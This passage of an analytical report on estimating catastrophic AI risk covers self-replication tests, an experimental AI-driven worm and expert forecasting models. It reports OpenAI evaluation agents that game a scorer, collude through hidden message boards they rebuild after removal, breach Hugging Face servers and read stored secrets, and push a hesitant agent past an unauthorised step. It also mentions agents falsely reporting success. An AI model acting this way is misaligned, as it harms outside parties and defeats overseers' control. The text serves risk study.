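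He also suggests that cutting access a thousandfold would cut the risk almost a thousandfold. This is true only if willing people are very scarce. If 8,000 people would give the order and a restriction left a random one in a thousand with access, eight would remain, and B would still be nearly 1. The restriction has to screen out dangerous people in particular, and even then it works only while nobody can download an equally capable open-weight model.

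### Tests of self-replication

ChaosGPT lacked the ability to survive and spread, which researchers have since measured in other models. RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks from UK AISI, covers four areas: obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's parameters out of a secure system, installing the copy on a new machine, and keeping it running there for a long time. The first models tested could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread, but they struggled with the identity checks some services require.

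UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 shows that success rates on its replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. UK AISI cautions that it measured these gains only in controlled, simplified environments. The tests also examine each ability separately, and UK AISI does not claim that a model that passed every task could replicate from start to finish. If an agent had to succeed once in each of the four areas, with an independent 60% chance in each, it would complete the whole sequence about 13% of the time. With a 5% chance in each, it would do so once in 160,000 attempts on average.

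*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) suggests that these abilities might soon be widely available. In its experiments, Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on consumer hardware, already matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

### The Toronto program

The University of Toronto worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next) combined hacking and copying in one system. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, with no human intervention during the runs.

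| Average over 15 runs | Machines out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Program correctly identified a weakness | 31.3 |
| Program gained administrator-level control | 23.1 |
| Program installed a working copy of itself | 20.4 |

Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so owners can stop them by fixing a few flaws. This worm worked out an attack for each machine. When given public advisories, it also succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended.

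Individual attempts succeeded 44% of the time, and most failures occurred because the model wrote faulty code. Repeated attempts made up for this, since each new copy of the program could attack machines that other copies had failed to take over. The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) described a worm capable of targeting "any known flaw" in the world's computers, which is more than the experiment showed. On average, the program failed to take over about ten of the 33 machines, although the team had planted at least one usable weakness on every one.

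The network also had no antivirus software, intrusion detection or active firewall. The team deliberately left out stealth features and withheld details that could help someone copy the work. The worm spread to about three machines a day, which is slow compared with older worms.

The paper claims that the worm can run on stolen computing power, so each new infection would cost the attacker nothing. In the main runs, however, the model ran on a shared pool of the researchers' own processors. The researchers separately tested whether the worm could set up the model on a captured machine, and it succeeded in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The worm can therefore spread and can set up the model on captured machines, but nobody has shown the two working together to sustain a long outbreak.

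*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) interprets the results as stronger evidence of adaptation than of an ability to hide. It suggests that a worm that had spread widely could keep running after its author was no longer involved, but that dividing networks into separate zones, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and installing patches would still interrupt it.

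Worms can do enormous damage without AI. Guan and colleagues cite NotPetya, which caused over $10 billion in losses in 2017 by exploiting a flaw that software owners could have patched months earlier. That is ten times the financial threshold in California's law, though not all of the loss would count as property damage. An adaptive worm that did as much damage as NotPetya would be a catastrophe by that measure, but it would first have to get past defences that the Toronto network lacked.

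### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was misalignment rather than misuse under the classification by Shah and colleagues, because no outsider directed it and nobody at OpenAI asked for it. It still shows what a large group of agents can do in pursuit of a goal.

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Some tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave one another messages in a shared internal service.

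Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets.

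The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the hidden codes, but they warned in their messages that the scorer would reject a code obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how a code was obtained, so the attack gained them nothing.

ChaosGPT failed to recruit a single agent in 2023, but in July 2026 one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents ran experiments for the group even though they risked failing their own tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because its next step was unauthorised. Another agent then posted a go-ahead and a six-minute deadline. One agent's refusal may therefore do little to prevent harm if hundreds of others can pressure it or do the work themselves.

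Stopping the group was also hard. OpenAI erased an earlier message board while repairing the service in early July, but agents had built a new one by 8 July. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, after about 17,600 recorded actions (Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July. It could then shut down the runs and lock away the main model because everything was on computers it controlled.

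Some of the finer details are uncertain. Wijk and colleagues had so much text to analyze that they delegated much of the work to AI agents they call "often-unreliable", and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

### What still limits a delegated attack

OpenAI gave its agents a very strong model and a great deal of computing power, both of which an attacker would have to pay for or steal. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their investigation alone used about $400,000 worth of AI credits, which OpenAI provided free. A worm that steals computing power avoids this expense, but it needs machines with suitable processors, and their owners may notice the extra use. Only five of the 33 machines in Toronto had suitable processors.

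Refusals offer some protection when the goal is as blunt as ChaosGPT's, but less when an agent breaks the goal into steps that resemble ordinary security testing. The Toronto team used its open-weight model as published, so any training the model had to refuse harmful requests did not prevent the attacks.

An agent may also fail to pursue the goal it was given. ChaosGPT set out to end humanity and ended up posting on Twitter. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident abandoned their own tasks and took up the goals of others. If a plan takes 1,000 steps and the agent has a 0.1% chance at each step of permanently drifting from its goal, it has only a 37% chance of still pursuing that goal at the end (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). An agent might also cheat, as OpenAI's agents did, and falsely report success.

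AI agents that stray from their instructions are a serious drawback for an attacker with a particular target. They matter less to someone who wants destruction of any kind, because an agent that switches from attacking a power company to attacking a hospital still serves that goal.

Digital skill doesn't remove the physical obstacles either. Killing as many people as ChaosGPT was told to would probably require a weapon, such as a pathogen, that somebody has to make in a laboratory. An agent might hire people who don't know what the work is for, as Bengio suggests, but it would still face the same DNA screening, failed experiments and suspicious neighbours as a human plotter.

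### Where misuse becomes loss of control

Most attackers have good reasons to keep control of an agent they release. An extortionist can't expect to be paid for stopping an attack he has no way to stop, and a spy doesn't want a program to spread so widely that it is noticed. A state would have to worry about damage to its own hospitals and power stations. Uncontrolled releases would come mainly from people who don't care how far the damage spreads or who misjudge what they are starting.

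Suppose someone releases a self-copying agent to ruin a former employer, and it goes on to attack the company's suppliers and then a water utility. The attack on the employer is misuse, because he intended it. He also caused the later harm, but he did not choose it and cannot stop it. The damage to the utility is much the same whether the agent misread its instructions or followed them too broadly. Freeing an AI in the belief that it deserves liberty would not be misuse, because the person intends no harm, but the result could be the same.

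An attack handed over entirely to an AI could fall within California's definition of catastrophic risk if it did enough damage, because no human would be meaningfully overseeing the AI.

Once an attacker has lost control of a self-copying agent, arresting the attacker would also not stop it. Arrests interrupted Aum's weapons work in 1990, but the agent's copies would keep running until the owners of the infected machines found and removed them.

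## Attempts to estimate the added risk

A government or company would want to know the total risk that AI adds before deciding how much to spend on safeguards. None of the incidents or experiments described so far provides that figure, but three groups have tried to estimate it. One built numerical models of nine kinds of cyberattack, another asked a panel to forecast epidemics, and the third published predictions about the first major terrorist attack that AI makes possible.

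### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula of actors, attempts, chance of success and damage to nine scenarios, which range from amateurs sending phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. Two pairs of scenarios, one on ransomware and one on infrastructure sabotage, compare a small target with a large one to see whether AI helps attackers move up to better-defended victims.

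The scenario with the most human input is ransomware against small businesses. The attackers are at the third of five skill levels. They break into a business through software it exposes to the internet, steal its data, lock its machines and demand money.

The researchers first estimated the yearly loss without useful AI, mostly from records made before attackers widely used it. They split the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. The attack's chance of success is the product of the steps' chances, as in the four-step example from the opening section.

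The researchers measured AI's ability with two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. In October 2025 the best scores were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached then judged what such scores mean for real attacks. They imagined an attacker with an AI that could solve a given task and all easier ones, and estimated each factor in the model. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert made 50 sets of estimates. Each set included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts discussed their reasons in a workshop and then revised their figures.

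A computer combined the answers by repeated random sampling, known as Monte Carlo simulation. It picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from the ranges that this expert had given, and calculated the yearly loss. Many repetitions produced a spread of possible losses. For quantities such as the number of attempts, the researchers used a distribution whose average is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

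If an expert thinks 30 attempts a year is most likely but anything from 20 to 100 is possible, the average is 40. Multiplying the experts' best guesses would therefore understate the expected loss whenever their ranges extend further above those guesses than below them.

The next table follows the ransomware scenario from baseline to estimate for two imaginary experts. All its figures are invented.

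| | Groups | Attempts per group per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 20 | 5% | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Cautious expert, with AI | 110 | 25 | 6% | $200,000 | $33 million |
| Alarmed expert, with AI | 200 | 60 | 10% | $300,000 | $360 million |

The average of the two estimates with AI is about $197 million, nearly ten times the baseline, although one of the experts expects an increase of only 65%. In the real results, a few very high estimates also pulled the average of the human experts' simulated losses above at least three quarters of the individual results.

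### What the nine models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 raised the estimated risk above the baseline. The estimate was much higher still for a hypothetical AI that could do every task in both benchmarks. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. It helped most with getting into systems, running malicious code and doing the final damage.

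The researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so seven out of nine shouldn't be read as a finding about cybercrime in general. They also assumed that attackers could use all of the AI's abilities, with no safeguards.

Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, small-business ransomware. To get estimates for all nine, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts, and one human specialist checked its figures for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were close to the humans', but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities in the formula were 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37 (1 ÷ 0.3³). The researchers found that the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more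 than ten times as high as the simulated ones.

This gap weakens the finding that no factor dominated. If the language model underestimates how many attackers and attempts AI will add, it will also underestimate their share of the increase. The human estimates had problems too. One expert, who apparently ignored the baseline, gave a figure one third as large, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

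Murray and colleagues describe their exact numbers as illustrations, not forecasts, and advise against using them for decisions at present. They published the figures so that other experts could say which ones they reject. Doing so has already shown that people who agree fairly well about whether an attack will work differ enormously about how many attacks there will be.

### Forecasts of epidemics that people cause

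Biological forecasts have even less data behind them, because there are no yearly crime figures to use as a baseline. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study run by the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked a panel of forecasters about such epidemics.

The panel estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, first as a baseline and then assuming AI reached certain abilities. The second estimate was higher, but it fell when the panel also assumed safeguards.

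The table below uses invented yearly chances to show what such estimates imply. It assumes that the chance stays constant and each epidemic kills exactly 100,000 people.

| | Yearly chance | Chance of at least one in ten years | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.2% | 2.0% | 200 |
| AI reaches the stated abilities | 1.0% | 9.6% | 1,000 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 3.9% | 400 |

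On these figures, safeguards remove 0.6 of the 0.8 percentage points that AI adds to the risk. A reduction that large would probably require safeguards that cover every buyer of DNA and every capable model, and the safeguards in place in 2026 do not have that coverage.

The forecasters also misjudged when AI would reach the stated abilities. A conditional forecast can still be right despite this mistake, because it concerns what happens once the abilities exist. But anyone who uses it to estimate the risk in a particular year also needs to know when AI reaches those abilities.

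Misjudging when an ability will arrive can also distort the conditional forecast. A forecaster who expected the ability only in the 2030s may have pictured a world that also had cheap automated laboratories and better design tools. Part of the forecast increase in risk would then come from those other advances, and the estimate for the same ability in a 2025 laboratory could be lower.

In the laboratory trial with novices, chatbots helped participants far less than forecasters had expected, which is another reason for caution. So forecasters can be wrong about both when AI gains an ability and how much that ability helps someone in a laboratory. These errors may push a risk estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows whether they cancel out.

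### Predictions about the first major attack

The Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* on 15 October 2026. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, wrote it with Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich at Harvard. In a pre-mortem, a group imagines that something has already gone wrong and works out which decisions led to it. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen.

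Casper explained the work in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). He counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The table lists four expectations from the interview.

| What Casper expects | The evidence he gives |
|---|---|
| A major attack will happen eventually, and the risk may be credible within months or a year or two, if not already | Dangerous AI abilities have tended to spread widely once they exist |
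| It will probably involve an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one | Developers of closed models have many layers of protection available, while open models are hard to protect |
| An open-weight model may match the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026 | Open models have stayed about six months behind closed ones |
| Cybersecurity will go through a period of disruption, though perhaps not a lasting one | Recent models are already better than people at persistent attacks and at finding flaws |

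The evidence is strongest for hacking, where researchers and companies have published many tests and incidents. AISI's measured lag of four to seven months also fits Casper's estimate of six months. For biology and chemistry, Casper stresses the uncertainty, because there is less open research and there has been no major incident so far. He says that models "were consulted" about making toxic substances in connection with the Red Fort attack in Delhi. That attack was a bombing, so it is evidence of an interest in chemical weapons, but very little evidence of whether AI could have helped anyone make one.

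His expectation about open-weight models has some independent support. Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 models, including some from which users had stripped the safeguards, and all of the stripped models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. One of Meta's models scored 97 out of 100 for safety as released and about 3 with its safeguards removed. Removing safeguards is free, and for small models it takes minutes.

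Open and closed models scored similarly in this test, although Casper says that open models are often less safe even before anyone alters them. The scores measure only refusals, so they leave out account bans and monitoring, which only a company that hosts its model can use. The test also did not check whether anyone could have carried out the models' advice.

A prediction about "poorly safeguarded" models needs to define that term before an attack happens. Almost any AI-assisted attack will involve either an open-weight model or a closed model whose safeguards failed, and people will be tempted afterwards to call any failed safeguards poor. The definition must therefore set a standard that a closed model could meet and still be misused, because otherwise the prediction could not be wrong.

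A single event is also weak evidence of which forecaster was right. Suppose Casper gives a 90% chance that the first major attack will fit his description, and a sceptic gives 60%. If the attack does fit, a reader who started out giving each view a 50% chance of being the better one should raise Casper's to 60% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)). Until a major attack happens, nobody can test predictions about its form.

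The paper covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks, but not attacks with guns or ordinary bombs. Juelich (2026), who co-wrote it, has since described the use of AI with such weapons in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, a version of which appears in Homeland Security Newswire. She writes that the Nigerian group Boko Haram has built AI into its fighting and daily operations. Her article draws on interviews with 27 former members, who told her that the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to operate captured weapons, try new tactics and study attacks that had failed.

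Former members may exaggerate or misremember, and their accounts give no comparison with a similar group without AI. Juelich says no known case has reached the scale of a mass-casualty catastrophe. But Boko Haram already has fighters and weapons, so modest help from AI could still add deaths across many attacks, even if no single attack counted as major. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional attacks about as much weight as chemical, biological and nuclear ones.

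### Rare events and shared mistakes

Forecasters normally learn from being wrong. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day can soon check whether it rains on about 30% of those days. Nobody can check a 0.2% yearly chance of an epidemic this way.

Suppose 50 years have passed without a deliberately caused epidemic that killed 100,000 people. The chance of such a record would be 90% if the yearly risk were 0.2% (0.998⁵⁰), and 61% if it were 1%. The record rules out a yearly risk of 10%, which would leave only a 0.5% chance of 50 years without such an epidemic, but it is too short to distinguish a baseline of 0.2% from a risk five times as high. Almost all of it also predates chatbots, so it doesn't directly measure the risk they add.

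Murray and colleagues, in the companion paper on their method, accept that data on harm from AI are too scarce to confirm most risk models. Their answer is to ask experts, and to ask several of them so that individual errors average out. This works only as far as the errors are independent. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of r, then n experts are worth as much as this number of independent ones:

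n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, nine experts count as 1.8 independent ones and 50 count as just under two, and adding more would never bring the total above two. A correlation this high is plausible among people who read the same studies and discuss the same incidents, though nobody has measured it for these panels. Five characters played by one language model probably share even more of their mistakes. In the ransomware scenario, the characters differed from one another less than the human experts did, which may reflect a lack of variety more than real agreement.

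Experts' stated confidence may not help much either. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were unusual, as they should if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08.

### Benchmarks and real attacks

The cyber risk models use AI test scores to estimate harm from crime, and these estimates are least reliable when the test has little in common with the crime. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, although several of their scenarios depend on it, so they had to estimate how much AI helps with such steps from its performance on hacking puzzles and software flaws. An AI model could become much more persuasive without improving its Cybench score, and the estimated risk would stay the same.

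Linking risk to scores lets analysts estimate the risk from a new model without questioning the experts again. But once models solve every task, the estimate cannot rise any further, even if they become more capable. The link may also change as defenders get the same tools. If companies use AI to fix the flaws that it can find, a given score will correspond to fewer successful attacks than the experts assumed.

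### Scenarios that nobody listed

Adding up the risk of the listed scenarios also leaves out any that analysts have not thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that have only been imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Probabilities are hard to estimate for the second group and cannot be assigned to the third until someone imagines a scenario. They also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience.

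The nine cyber models are open to this criticism because the researchers preferred kinds of attack that had often happened before. The models leave out two ways ordinary crime could become a catastrophe: attacks through a shared supplier, like the one on ConnectWise's customers, and programs that spread by themselves.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance specialists, working separately, estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The two groups would repeat this regularly. Their simplest model treats total losses over a period t as

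X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes in that period and each Z is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes occur at a constant rate and the losses do not depend on it, the expected yearly loss is the rate times the average loss. Both figures will be wrong if the list omits an important type of event.

There is a precedent in an American law on terrorism insurance. Under it, the government gives insurers a precise description of an invented attack, such as a radioactive bomb in Atlanta, and asks what they would have to pay. Insurers can answer because they know which buildings and workers they cover. Their losses from a new pathogen would be harder to estimate, because its effects depend on how it spreads and how people respond.

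The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many of the expected threats remain hypothetical and are often based more on worst-case speculation than on demonstrated use. A vivid story can also make an unlikely event feel probable, even though each added detail makes that exact sequence less likely.

Separating the writers from the people who set the probabilities is meant to guard against this. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the method can reduce exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers, because a detailed story contains specific steps that someone can examine and find implausible. The method cannot show how many scenarios are still missing, but comparing two teams' lists would give a rough estimate. If each team lists 20 scenarios and ten appear on both lists, a formula that ecologists use to estimate animal populations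 gives a total of 40 (20 × 20 ÷ 10), of which the teams would have found 30. If the teams share blind spots, the true total is higher.

### Decisions that need an estimate anyway

Some assessments respond to this uncertainty by using words instead of numbers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), for example, judges it "likely or probable" that more conflict among lesser powers would increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. This avoids false precision, but it gives only the direction of the change. A rise in the yearly risk from 0.3% to 0.31% would fit the statement as well as a rise to 3%, and the two would justify very different policies.

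Carpenter and colleagues argue that firms, regulators or both will have to put figures on the risk whether or not there is strict regulation. Even someone who decides to do nothing is assuming that the risk is small enough to accept. Suppose a set of safeguards costs $1 billion a year, including the cost of delayed research, and a government will pay $5 million to prevent a death. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people would then count as a $500 billion loss, and the safeguards would be worth their cost if they lowered its yearly chance by more than 0.2 percentage points. A minister who rejects them is assuming that they would lower it by less, even if he never mentions a probability.

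The calculation also shows how accurate an estimate has to be. If forecasters expect a reduction of 0.6 points, as in the invented table on epidemics, the safeguards would be worth buying even if the true reduction were half that. If the safeguards cost $2.5 billion a year instead, the break-even point would be 0.5 points, and a small error in the forecast could reverse the decision. The human and simulated experts on ransomware sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, so their figures can support only choices that would be right at both ends of that range.

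Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts ten times the baseline damage when yearly records show no change, which would be a clear reason to review the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. Comparing predictions with records is only a partial check, since losses could stay level because defences improved as fast as attacks did. There are at least enough ransomware attacks each year to make this comparison. For an epidemic with a 1% chance of happening in any year, people will have to decide on safeguards long before there is enough data to tell whether the forecast was right.
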